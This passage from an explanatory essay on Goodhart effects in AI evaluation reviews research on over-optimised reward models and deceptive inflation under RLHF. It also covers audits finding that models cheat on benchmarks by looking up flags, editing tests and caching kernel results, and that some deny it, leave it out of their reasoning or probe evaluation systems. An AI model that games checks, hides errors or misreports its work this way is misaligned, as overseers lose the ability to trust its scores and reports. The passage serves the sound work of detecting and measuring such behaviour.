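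If the rule is right, protection against over-optimisation grows very slowly as data are added. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40 per cent. The rule is still provisional, though. The mathematical model assumes that learning about one answer gives no information about another, which isn't true of a real reward model. The experiments also used neither human judges nor full training of a language model.

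The effect of the optimised model's own ability is less settled. Gao and colleagues found that a larger language model gained less from optimisation but didn't over-optimise more, and its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that they compared only two model sizes. It also cites work in which more capable agents exploited flawed rewards more, earning a higher proxy reward and a lower true one. The findings may conflict because reward models and hand-written rewards behave differently. A limit found with one system may not be safe for a more capable one.

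### What the proxy leaves out

Some proxies are accurate but measure only part of what matters. The philosopher Sven Neth examines when this does harm, using a model that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell published in 2020. In the model, the true value of a situation depends on several features, the proxy counts only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs. Maximising the proxy then pushes every omitted feature to its lowest possible level, because any resources still spent on those features could raise the proxy instead. Holmstrom and Milgrom's worker likewise puts no effort into the unmeasured task.

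Whether maximising a proxy does harm depends on the starting point. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example in which the true value is happiness, *x*, plus beauty, *y*. Neither can fall below zero, and limited resources keep 2^x + 2^y to at most 20. The best possible total is about 6.64, with about 3.32 of each. Maximising a proxy that counts only happiness leads to *x* = 4.25 and *y* = 0, for a total of 4.25. This is a loss if the world started with 3 of each, a total of 6, but a slight gain if it started with 2 of each, a total of 4.

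Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had proposed a condition under which optimising the proxy eventually becomes costly. Neth objects that it guarantees harm only if the neglected features can fall far enough, and that it excludes any true value with a limit to how bad things can get. Neth offers two conditions instead:

- **Minimal Balance:** every best possible situation has at least one neglected feature above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then can't produce the best result.
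- **Actual Balance:** some neglected feature is above its minimum now, and every possible situation with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy then leaves things worse than doing nothing.

In the example, Minimal Balance holds from either starting point, but Actual Balance holds only when the world starts with 3 of each. A university department that rewards the number of papers probably meets Actual Balance too, if its current papers have some significance and no number of worthless papers would make up for losing that significance.

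A measurer can often judge these conditions without a formula for the true value, by listing what the score leaves out and deciding whether losing any of it entirely would be worse than the present situation. But Neth's results concern the long run, when the optimiser has taken the proxy as far as it can go. They don't estimate how soon the harm begins, and a short period of optimisation may do a lot of good before then.

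### Is harm the default for general-purpose AI?

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that strong Goodhart effects are a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI under continued optimisation. Developers can't write down everything they want, and training never achieves even the written objective exactly, so there is always some error. They argue that to avoid a strong effect, the error must have a lighter tail than the goal. They think this is unlikely for a system meant to satisfy complicated human preferences, because the error can grow in any of the many respects the objective leaves open. Since nobody can work out the breaking point in advance, they want a limit on how far developers optimise such systems.

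The first part of this argument is hard to dispute. The step to a default is weaker, because not knowing the error's tail isn't evidence that it is heavy. The results on tails also cover only particular families of distributions, as Maier and colleagues acknowledge, and Majka and El-Mhamdi's work suggests that the relation between error and goal can matter as much as the tail. There is also evidence of milder outcomes. Normally distributed errors never make selection harmful, the two reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked light-tailed, and most of Karwowski and colleagues' experiments showed no drop.

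Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, suggest how both sides could be right. They agree that most known reward hacking has been harmless, but argue that a fixed objective based only on outcomes tends to lead to catastrophe once a system is capable enough. An untrained robot falls over and does little damage, but a superintelligent one could rearrange the world to achieve a nearly arbitrary goal. Making the objective safe would take an impractical amount of information about what people want, whereas limiting the system's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results. Something similar happens on a small scale in the maze colony, where breeding helps the navigators at first and then removes them.

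The milder results are therefore weaker evidence about future systems than they first appear. They come from simple distributions, small simulated worlds and modest reward models, and each covers a limited amount of optimisation. They do show that a measurer can often gain from optimising an imperfect score, but a developer who plans to optimise much harder than anyone has tested can't count on the same result. Maier and colleagues are probably right that the breaking point is hard to predict, so the developer needs an independent way to check progress towards the goal during training. Even that check may give a late warning because, as Neth points out, the harm from optimising a proxy can take time to appear.

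## Why the score cannot show how it was earned

If two processes give the same distribution of scores, a measurer can't tell them apart by collecting more scores, so extra scores aren't an independent check on progress. Evidence about which process is at work has to come from what the measurer already knew or from observing something besides the score.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact. Let A and B be two processes, such as navigating and pushing the panel, and let s₁ to sₙ be the scores from *n* independent runs. Then

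P(A | s₁…sₙ) / P(B | s₁…sₙ) = P(A)/P(B) × P(s₁ | A)/P(s₁ | B) × … × P(sₙ | A)/P(sₙ | B)

The left-hand side is the odds of A against B after the measurer has seen the scores, and P(A)/P(B) is the odds beforehand. Each of the other fractions compares how likely a score is under A and under B. If scores have the same distribution under A and B, these fractions all equal 1, so the odds don't change even after a million runs.

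Real processes rarely match so exactly, and small differences add up. If each run multiplies the odds by 1.1 on average, 25 runs multiply them by about 11. But the measurer can use such a difference only if they know which distribution belongs to which process, and they can't learn that from the scores. If a colony's times fall into two clusters, there are probably two kinds of mouse, but the measurer can't tell from the times alone what either kind does in the maze.

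### A pass mark that stops working

Navigators and panel-pushers both pass on every run, so their records of passes and failures are identical. Wanderers never pass. The chance that a passing mouse is a navigator is therefore

P(navigator | pass) = navigators / (navigators + panel-pushers)

At the start, the probability that a passing mouse is a navigator is 9/(9 + 1), or 90 per cent. Each round of breeding multiplies the navigators by 3 and the panel-pushers by 10, so the odds of this fall to three-tenths of their previous value. Over four rounds they go from 9 to 2.7, 0.81, 0.24 and 0.07.

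| Round | Pass rate | Solve rate | Chance that a passing mouse is a navigator | Pass rate with the panel nailed shut from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 9% | 90% | 9% |
| 1 | 29% | 21% | 73% | 23% |
| 2 | 67% | 30% | 45% | 47% |
| 3 | 93% | 18% | 20% | 73% |
| 4 | 99% | 7% | 7% | 89% |

The maze, the stopwatch and the 60-second mark stay the same throughout. In the starting population, learning that a mouse has passed raises the chance that it is a navigator from 9 to 90 per cent. By round 4 it raises the chance only from 6.7 to 6.8 per cent, because a pass still rules out a wanderer but there are hardly any wanderers left.

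The trend doesn't reveal the problem either, because the pass rate also climbs every round in a colony with no loose panel. It climbs faster in the gamed colony, but a researcher who didn't know what pace to expect would probably take that as good news.

A researcher might have filmed a hundred mice before the breeding began and correctly reported that nine passes in ten came from navigators. By round 2, the true share would be half that. The check describes only the population at the time, so the measurer needs to repeat it after any substantial optimisation.

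Two AI systems can also earn almost the same number of passes in very different ways. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) inspected the runs and found that Opus had gamed 1 of its 22 recorded passes, while GPT-Sol had gamed 10 of its 21.

### Scores too good to be honest

Exact times contain more information than passes, and sometimes one time is enough to reveal a shortcut. Suppose the shortest route through the passages is 30 metres and no mouse averages more than 1.5 metres a second in a maze. A mouse that follows the passages then needs at least 20 seconds, so a mouse that finishes in 12 must have taken a shortcut. In Bayes' rule, the probability of a 12-second time for a navigator is zero, so a single run is conclusive. This is consistent with the general argument, because the 20-second minimum comes from knowledge of mazes and mice and not from the times themselves.

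Some AI benchmarks have such bounds. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) sets 235 problems in writing *kernels*, the small programs that do the heavy calculation on a graphics processor. Each problem has a "speed-of-light" time, calculated from the number of arithmetic operations, the amount of data the kernel has to move, and the processor's top speed at each. For example, if a kernel must move 8 gigabytes and the processor can move at most 8 terabytes a second, no honest kernel can take less than a thousandth of a second. The researchers, at the chipmaker NVIDIA, ran an AI agent on all the problems and flagged 14.5 per cent of its submissions for reward hacking.

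*Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes agents that reported implausibly large speedups on similar work. In one exploit, the kernel did the calculation once and returned the stored result on every later run. It still passed the correctness checks, but its speed was suspicious.

The bound is simplest when honest success is impossible. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) took programming tasks from existing benchmarks and altered the tests to contradict the written description. In one task, a function should return 2, but the altered test passes only if it returns 3. The instructions tell the model to follow the description and to stop and report any faulty test. A model that follows them should pass none of the tasks, so any pass reveals a shortcut. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered value and 2.9 per cent of the simpler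 tasks from LiveCodeBench.

These figures measure how often GPT-5 takes a shortcut when there is no honest way to pass, which may be quite different from how often it games ordinary tasks. Some of the shortcuts are also fairly mild. *EvilGenie* (2025), another benchmark of reward hacking, points out that many of them correct a faulty test, although the instructions forbade changing the tests.

A bound is useful only if it is right. Zhong and colleagues had a language model write the alterations, then ran known correct solutions to the SWE-bench tasks and removed any alteration that still let them pass. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, had to remove 54 of 348 SWE-bench tasks of one type and 66 of 348 of another because the altered test files were broken, and some didn't compile. A broken test file can fail every solution, gamed or honest, which would make a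 model look more honest than it is.

Lin and colleagues note that simple hardware bounds can greatly overestimate the speed that some calculations can reach. For those calculations, a gamed kernel could run faster than every legitimate one and still stay within the bound.

The larger problem is that an optimiser can learn to stay within the bound. Suppose the researcher starts voiding every time under 20 seconds. A mouse that hesitates for ten seconds and then pushes the panel takes 22 seconds, so its time counts, and it is still nearly twice as fast as a navigator. Breeding from the fastest mice will now favour hesitant panel-pushers. A system that can reason about its score could stay within the bound more directly, for instance by adding a short delay to a kernel that returns a stored result. A bound is therefore most useful for checking scores from a system that hasn't been optimised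 against it.

### Evaluators who see only part of a run

Developers often train AI systems on people's judgements. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the reward comes from a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of runs or answers. The problem remains because people judge only what they see, even though they can take in much more than a stopwatch can.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), by Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray, describes an early case from work with DeepMind on training simulated robots. An evaluator watched two video clips at a time and chose the one closer to the goal. One robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned instead to hold its hand between the object and the camera. On video this looked the same as a real grasp, so the evaluators' choices did not favor real grasps over false ones. The researchers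 solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a mathematical account of such failures. In their model, each run has a true value, G, but the evaluator sees only an observation, *o*, such as a video or a log file. Several different runs may produce the same observation. The evaluator has a belief, B, about how likely each of them is, and judges the observation by its expected value:

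G_obs = Σ B(run | o) × G(run)

When comparing two runs, the evaluator usually picks the one with the higher G_obs, and is more likely to do so when the difference is larger. Ordinary RLHF assumes the evaluator has seen everything, so it treats G_obs as the true value and trains the system to raise it.

Lang and colleagues illustrate this with an AI agent that installs software and an evaluator that sees only a log. The agent first installs a driver for a graphics processor. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, a package that lets other programs use the processor for calculation. It can also turn off error messages during the attempt.

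The driver is worth 1 point. A working copy of CUDA adds 10, a failed attempt subtracts 5, and hiding the failure subtracts 1 more. If the log records the driver but has no entry for CUDA, the agent may have stopped there, for a total of 1, or hidden a failure, for a total of −5. Suppose the evaluator considers these equally likely. The evaluator's expected total for such a log is then ½ × 1 + ½ × (−5) = −2. Suppose also that the CUDA installation works half the time.

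| What the agent does after installing the driver | Average true value | Average value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any errors | ½ × 11 + ½ × (−4) = 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any errors | ½ × 11 + ½ × (−5) = 3.0 | ½ × 11 + ½ × (−2) = 4.5 |

The best policy is to try CUDA and log any errors, but training on this evaluator's choices produces an agent that hides them. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. The agent's policy makes the evaluator overestimate its runs more than the best policy does, here by an average of 1.5 points, so it looks better. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive.

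A very suspicious evaluator could prevent this. A failure recorded in the log is worth −4, and a log with no entry for CUDA looks better than that unless the evaluator thinks the chance that a failure was left out is more than five in six.

Too much suspicion causes a different failure. Suppose the installation works only one time in ten, so the agent should stop, which is worth 1. If the evaluator is 90 per cent sure that a missing entry means a hidden failure, stopping looks worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−5) = −4.4. Trying CUDA and logging the errors is worth 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × (−4) = −2.5, and the evaluator estimates this value correctly. Hiding the errors looks slightly worse, at about −2.9. Training therefore produces an agent that attempts an installation that will probably fail, because the attempt proves that it isn't hiding anything. This is *overjustification*, in which the agent gives up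 true value to stop the evaluator underestimating it.

Lang and colleagues prove that if RLHF prefers a worse policy to the best one, the worse policy must show at least one of these failures. The proof assumes that a given run always produces the same observation. A policy's apparent value minus its true value equals the evaluator's average overestimate minus the average underestimate. This difference must be larger for the preferred policy, because it looks better than the best policy but is worse. The evaluator must therefore overestimate the preferred policy more, underestimate it less, or both.

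Good prior knowledge can make up for missing observations. If the evaluator knew the agent's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, the average apparent value would equal the average true value, even if the evaluator observed nothing. But training changes the policy, just as breeding changed the colony. An evaluator who correctly interpreted logs with no CUDA entry before training may badly misjudge them afterwards.

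Including the evaluator's beliefs in the training method can sometimes correct for what the evaluator can't see, but it can't recover information that the choices don't contain. In the example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent turned off the error messages. If the evaluator considers the two cases equally likely, their choices reveal only the average value of the two, which is 11. The evaluator would make the same choices if both were worth 11 or if the version with errors turned off were worth 21 and the other 1. No algorithm can determine which is true without further assumptions, and an agent trained on the values 21 and 1 would hide its errors.

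When Lang and colleagues tested this correction in small simulations, it led to the best policy in three of four cases, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth case, which has the same numbers as the table, the agent still hid its errors. For some situations, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) suggests the simpler precaution of training the reward model only on what the evaluator saw. This stops the reward model from linking the evaluator's choices to details the evaluator never saw, but it provides no information about what happened out of view.

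### Training on people's approval

The evaluators in these simulations are formulas. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested human evaluators. Thirty-five people judged answers to questions about a long text, with the text in front of them and three minutes for each answer. Ten students with programming experience judged programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests. The researchers already knew which answers were right.

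RLHF made the evaluators approve more of each model's output, but the output was hardly more correct than before. The evaluators also accepted more of the wrong answers.

| Task | Source of the reward in training | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Reward model trained on judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
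| Questions | Reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators' effort did not drop after training. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. The trained models' output was harder to judge. They produced more convincing made-up evidence and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and sometimes passed every test the evaluator wrote.

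Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) re-examined this experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found serious problems. The reward models for the questions task never received the text that the questions were about. The model in training received only the beginning of it, which in about 86 to 88 per cent of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The model could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

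Chandna and colleagues reran the version with general chatbot preferences, using a newer model (Llama 3.1 instead of Llama 2), the full text and some smaller fixes. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, and they saw no reward hacking. When they kept the newer model but cut the text again, accuracy was again near chance, but the reward hacking didn't return, so the original effect also depended on something besides the missing text. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators or rerun the other two versions. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, since real evaluators often can't check a long text.

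The original study is therefore poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF misleads people, although its paper presents the setup as standard practice. It better supports the narrower claim that when the source of the reward can't check an answer against the facts, training can produce more convincing wrong answers, even for people who have the text but little time. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in real products trained on users' feedback.

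Other studies since 2024 have found similar effects. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with the top rating from evaluators by 48 per cent, to more than 80 per cent. On a set of tasks called Marketplace, it also increased all four kinds of misleading language that the researchers measured: empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and *paltering* (misleading someone with true statements).

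The approval can also come from an AI system. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines training against scoring guides that language models wrote for values such as supportiveness and courtesy. Training could make the model more inclined to agree, though the paper claims this only for guides that expressed these values as validating the user, deferring to them or correcting them less. In those cases the judge followed the guide, and a high score didn't distinguish a supportive answer from a merely agreeable one.

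### Wouldn't a capable measurer notice?

Competent researchers often notice when something is wrong, but to do so they have to look at more than the score. Wen and colleagues say that developers can usually tell that a model is doing badly by reading a few of its answers. A researcher who has only the pass rates from the maze colony has no such evidence, so even a very clever one could not detect the problem.

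Reasoning more about the same evidence helps AI judges only a little, as *OSReward* (2026) shows. The judges decide whether an agent has completed a task on a computer, usually from the last five screenshots. In one test, 88 per cent of their errors were false positives, in which they accepted a task the agent had not completed. For tasks of more than 16 steps, the false-positive rate rose from 0.20 to 0.37, because five screenshots can't confirm that an agent completed a long task. Letting the judges reason before answering improved the weakest by 2.8 percentage points and the strongest by only 0.4. Adding more screenshots from the end of the run made no consistent difference, which suggests that extra evidence helps only if it includes what the judge was missing.

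Adding more tests of the same kind can fail to expose gaming for a similar reason. *EvilGenie* hides some programming tests from the agent to catch solutions written only to pass the visible ones. Some gamed solutions were wrong but passed the hidden tests too.

A researcher who has run many mazes will suspect a loose panel sooner and have a better idea of how fast a mouse can navigate the maze. But suspicion alone doesn't identify which mice pushed the panel. At round 2, 81 of every 181 passing mice are navigators, and a researcher who rejects every pass will reject the navigators along with the panel-pushers.

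Even people who have the relevant evidence miss many errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts caught 44 per cent of the planted errors overall, 29 per cent of those off by two points and 55 per cent of those off by four. They also wrongly objected to 10 per cent of the correct ratings.

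Chandna and colleagues noticed a problem with the experiment they were repeating when they looked at the trained model's answers. In any one training run, the model gave the same letter about 98 per cent of the time. Its accuracy of about 50 per cent did not reveal the problem, because a model that had learned nothing would score the same on questions with two possible answers.

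## Inspecting how the score was earned

A film of a single run can show a mouse going through a wall, which stopwatch times can't show, however many are collected. A navigator never goes through a wall, so a researcher who sees this knows the mouse isn't one. The camera has to cover the part of the maze where the mice behave differently, though, because they all set off in the same way.

With an AI system there is more to inspect than a path.

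| What the measurer inspects | Maze equivalent | What it adds to the score | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded actions, such as commands, searches and edits | A film of the path | The route the system took | An answer the system already knew |
| Written reasoning | None | Why it may have taken that route, and plans it dropped | Anything it didn't write down |
| The system's own account afterwards | None | Whether it describes the action as allowed | Errors and false denials |
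| Training data | A record of the mouse's earlier mazes and rewards | Where a habit or a remembered answer came from | Influences spread thinly over many examples |

### Two audits of one benchmark

A *transcript* is the record of an agent's run: the messages it received, the commands it gave, their results and any reasoning it wrote down. Auditors have examined many transcripts from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking challenges from past competitions. In each challenge, the agent has to break into a system or analyse software to find a secret string called the flag. People have published solutions to many of these challenges, so an agent with internet access may be able to look up the flag.

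In *Cheating on AI Agent Evaluations* (2025), Hamin and Edelman describe a search for cheating in old transcripts at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST. There were too many transcripts for people to read, so three AI models reviewed each one, as CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) explains. CAISI gave the models the task's intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on the benchmark, which made them more reliable. The models rated their confidence in each finding from 1 to 10. CAISI counted findings with an average confidence of at least 5, and people checked every reported case of successful cheating.

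| Benchmark | What the agents did | Share of transcripts in which it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Searched the internet for flags and walkthroughs | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code to suit the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's own version) | Crashed the target by brute force instead of using the intended weakness | 4.8% |

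The human checks matter because successful cheating was rare. Suppose agents game 10 runs in 1,000, and a reviewer catches nine of them but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the honest runs. The reviewer then raises about 50 false alarms, so fewer than one in six flagged runs was actually gamed.

CAISI presents its figures as lower bounds because the reviewers may have missed cases. Attempts were much more common than successes. CAISI found only four successful searches for Cybench flags, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. In another part of the review, all 14 models tried at least once to guess a flag, but none of the guesses worked.

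*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) found far more cheating on the same benchmark. The team ran 22 models on its 23 medium-difficulty tasks under three sets of instructions, for a total of 1,518 runs. The baseline instructions didn't mention cheating. The standard ones told the agent to solve the challenge legitimately, without searching for the solution or reading the flag from the test's own files. The severe ones listed the prohibited actions and threatened automatic failure.

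An AI model reviewed every transcript. The researchers read several hundred themselves and found that the model tended to miss signs of cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages, such as a search for flag files at step 200. This was a serious weakness because the average transcript had about 111 messages. They therefore added a program that looked for suspicious patterns, but it flagged too much, including commands that read a flag file as part of a legitimate attack on the target. The AI model re-examined the cases where the two disagreed, and a person settled those that remained.

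| Instructions | Pass rate | Solve rate | Passes that involved cheating | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 41.5% | 26.1% | 37.1% | 33.0% |
| Standard | 42.2% | 36.0% | 14.7% | 18.6% |
| Severe | 36.6% | 34.4% | 5.9% | 8.5% |

At baseline, 21 of the 22 models cheated. The exception, an older DeepSeek model, didn't pass a single task.

Kouremetis and colleagues argue that cheating inflated some models' scores by up to five times. That comparison counts only the tasks the models passed honestly, and some models could have passed more without cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 of the 23 tasks at baseline, but only 8 without cheating. Under the standard instructions it passed 20, all without cheating, so its baseline pass rate was a better guide to its honest ability than its baseline solve rate, which excludes passes obtained by cheating. GPT-5.4, the model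 with the fivefold inflation, went from 2 honest passes to 9. Both increases exceed the roughly four tasks by which two runs of the same model can differ by chance. Other models did not improve. Grok 4.20, for example, had two honest passes at baseline and one under the severe instructions.

Gaming can hide a skill as well as fake one, because an agent that finds the answer early doesn't need to do the work. The auditors' method also lowers the solve rate, because they counted a pass as involving cheating if the agent had searched for the challenge by name, even if it found nothing useful and then solved the challenge itself.

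Transcripts can also show that a low score is misleading. Under the standard instructions, Grok 4.20 ended 18 of its 23 runs within six messages, 13 of them without using any tool. The researchers saw that it hadn't really attempted the tasks and left those runs out, which reduced the total to 1,495. A table of passes and failures would have made the model look incapable. The case study *assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* likewise recommends checking for refusals and faulty tools.

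### Why the rates differ so much

The figures of 0.3 and 37.1 per cent have different denominators. CAISI measured successful cheating as a share of all transcripts, while Kouremetis and colleagues measured it as a share of passes. As a share of all baseline runs, their figure is 78 out of 506, or 15.4 per cent, which is still about 50 times CAISI's.

| | CAISI | Kouremetis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
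| Models | Available by 2025 | Mostly newer |
| Tasks | All 40 | 23 of medium difficulty |
| Internet access | Through general coding tools | Also through dedicated search and page-reading tools |
| What counts | Cheating that led directly to the solution | Any pass with a suspicious search or probe |
| Review | Three AI reviewers, with human checks of successes | AI reviewer, pattern-matching program and human review |

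Nobody has changed these one at a time, so we can't say how much each contributes. The instructions could account for a lot, since the severe ones cut cheated passes from 15.4 to 2.2 per cent of runs with the same models, tasks and reviewers. Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that other evaluations may have discouraged cheating by default. They also cite an earlier audit, Meerkat, which found cheating in 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs, or 3.4 per cent. That audit counted only cheating that succeeded, and required evidence that the agent had obtained a published solution.

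The auditors also disagree about what cheating is. NIST's *Background* defines it by the evaluator's intention, whether or not the agent broke a stated rule or understood that it was doing anything wrong. By that definition, the baseline agents in *Every Model Cheats* were cheating when they looked up solutions, although they had search tools and nobody had told them not to search. This seems harsh on the agents but right for judging the score, because a flag copied from a website doesn't support the claim that a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software.

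The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines cheating more narrowly, as an agent going outside the task's scope or breaking an explicit rule. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that every model AISI tested on hacking tasks tried to cheat. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the rate for each of the five models, based on 475 runs per model. Three of these models were also in *Every Model Cheats*.

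| Model | Attempts in AISI's tests | Baseline attempts in *Every Model Cheats* | Standard | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 56.5% | 30.4% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 21.7% | 8.7% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 43.5% | 21.7% | 4.3% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | – | – | – |

AISI's tasks had rules, so it makes sense that its rates are well below those in the baseline column. The comparison is rough, because the tasks differ and each figure from *Every Model Cheats* is based on only 23 runs, so 4.3 per cent is a single run. But it suggests that a cheating rate describes a model under particular conditions. Anyone who quotes one should also give the tools, the instructions and the definition of cheating.

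### Asking the system, and reading its reasoning

The simplest way to find out how a system got its score is to ask it. This worked when METR asked o3 about one of its exploits, but AISI found that models didn't consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and described them as wrong less than half the time. Some acknowledged the action but said it was allowed, which AISI thinks may sometimes have been a genuine misunderstanding.

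Written reasoning can be more revealing because the system produces it during the run. In seven runs under the severe instructions in *Every Model Cheats*, the model mentioned the rule in its reasoning and then broke it. AISI also saw models consider whether an action would be cheating and then take it anyway. But the models often wrote nothing about the cheating action. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much to write before each action, rarely wrote any reasoning for the actions that AISI classed as cheating.

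A plan to cheat in the reasoning is therefore strong evidence of gaming, but the absence of one is only weak evidence of honesty. Suppose a model games one pass in ten, mentions it in half of those cases, and never mentions cheating on an honest run. If the reasoning behind a pass doesn't mention cheating, the chance that the model gamed it falls only from 10 per cent to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.90), or about 5 per cent. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening, so written reasoning may also be getting less informative.

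A model's actions are harder to leave out of the record. In one of AISI's tests, a faulty set-up had made the task impossible. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage, and AISI learned of it without relying on the model's account.

### Grading the steps

When the task is a chain of reasoning, the measurer can grade each step as well as the answer. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct, but the method fails on almost every other fraction. A language model can also reach the right answer through bad reasoning. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions memorised answers, misleading cues and errors that cancel out.

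Training on final answers is called *outcome supervision*, and training on the steps is called *process supervision*. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared them on school arithmetic problems. In one version, a model learned from its own solutions that had reached the right answer, and in another, it learned to imitate solutions written by people. For some models, a reward model then chose the best of 96 attempts. People checked 200 solutions with correct answers from each model for faulty steps.

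| Training | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own solutions with correct answers | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation, plus a reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation, plus a reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The first two models scored about equally on final answers, but one had many more faulty solutions behind its correct answers. The size of the difference is uncertain because the checkers often disagreed. The figure of 19.8 per cent would be 7.9 per cent if both checkers had to find a fault and 31.7 per cent if one was enough. Surprisingly, the reward model trained only on final answers did almost as well as the one trained on steps. Its outputs matched people's grading of the steps better than they matched the final-answer labels it was trained on,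 though Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to these problems.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, found a clearer advantage for step grading, using a stronger model, harder problems and much more human feedback. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. A reward model learned from these labels to estimate the probability, *p*, that each step was correct, and scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities:

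score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

A solution with ten steps at 0.95 each scores 0.60. If one of those steps drops to 0.1, the score falls to 0.06, so one bad step is enough to give a solution a low score.

When this reward model chose among many solutions to each of 500 test problems, it picked one with the correct answer 78.2 per cent of the time. A reward model trained on final answers did so less often. The two had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison using the same solutions for both methods, and step grading again gave better results. This was partly because checking only the final answer rewards correct answers reached by faulty reasoning. But the test also checked only final answers, so it didn't measure how many of the chosen solutions were sound throughout.

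AI systems now write long proofs that may have no short answer to check, and grading the steps has become much harder. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians grade 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to recent competition problems, which took more than 500 hours, or about 16 minutes a step. They then tested 29 AI checkers using *balanced accuracy*, the average of a checker's accuracy on correct steps and its accuracy on incorrect ones, so a checker that approves everything scores 50 per cent.

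GPT-5 did best on individual steps, at 86.5 per cent, but scored only 70.6 per cent at finding the first error in a solution. The weaker checkers marked nearly every step as correct. One specialised step grader had led an older, easier error-finding benchmark with 78.3, but scored 37.3 on the same task here.

Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, found balanced accuracies between about 77 and 88 per cent when AI models judged whole proofs. The judges typically erred by repeating the proof's faulty reasoning and agreeing with it, or by filling a gap with their own argument and giving the proof credit for it. One of the researchers' remedies makes use of this gap-filling by asking the judge to repair the proof, and to reject it if the repair is more than trivial. A strict prompt that demanded step-by-step checking worked badly because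 it made the judges reject many correct proofs.

A correct answer may make graders more lenient. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026), AI graders almost never gave full marks to solutions with both a wrong answer and wrong reasoning. When the answer was right but the reasoning was wrong, the share given full marks ranged from 16.6 per cent for Claude Fable 5 to 74.8 per cent for OpenAI's older o1. The errors behind correct answers may also be subtler, which would explain some of the difference. Still, a measurer needs step grading most when wrong reasoning leads to a right answer, because checking the answer already catches the other cases.

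Adding up marks for separate steps can also go wrong. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) describes a proof that applied a valid theorem to a badly defined object. The theorem was meaningless there, but a grader that marked item by item still gave credit for using it. Taking a majority vote over repeated gradings didn't help, because the grader made the same mistake nearly every time.

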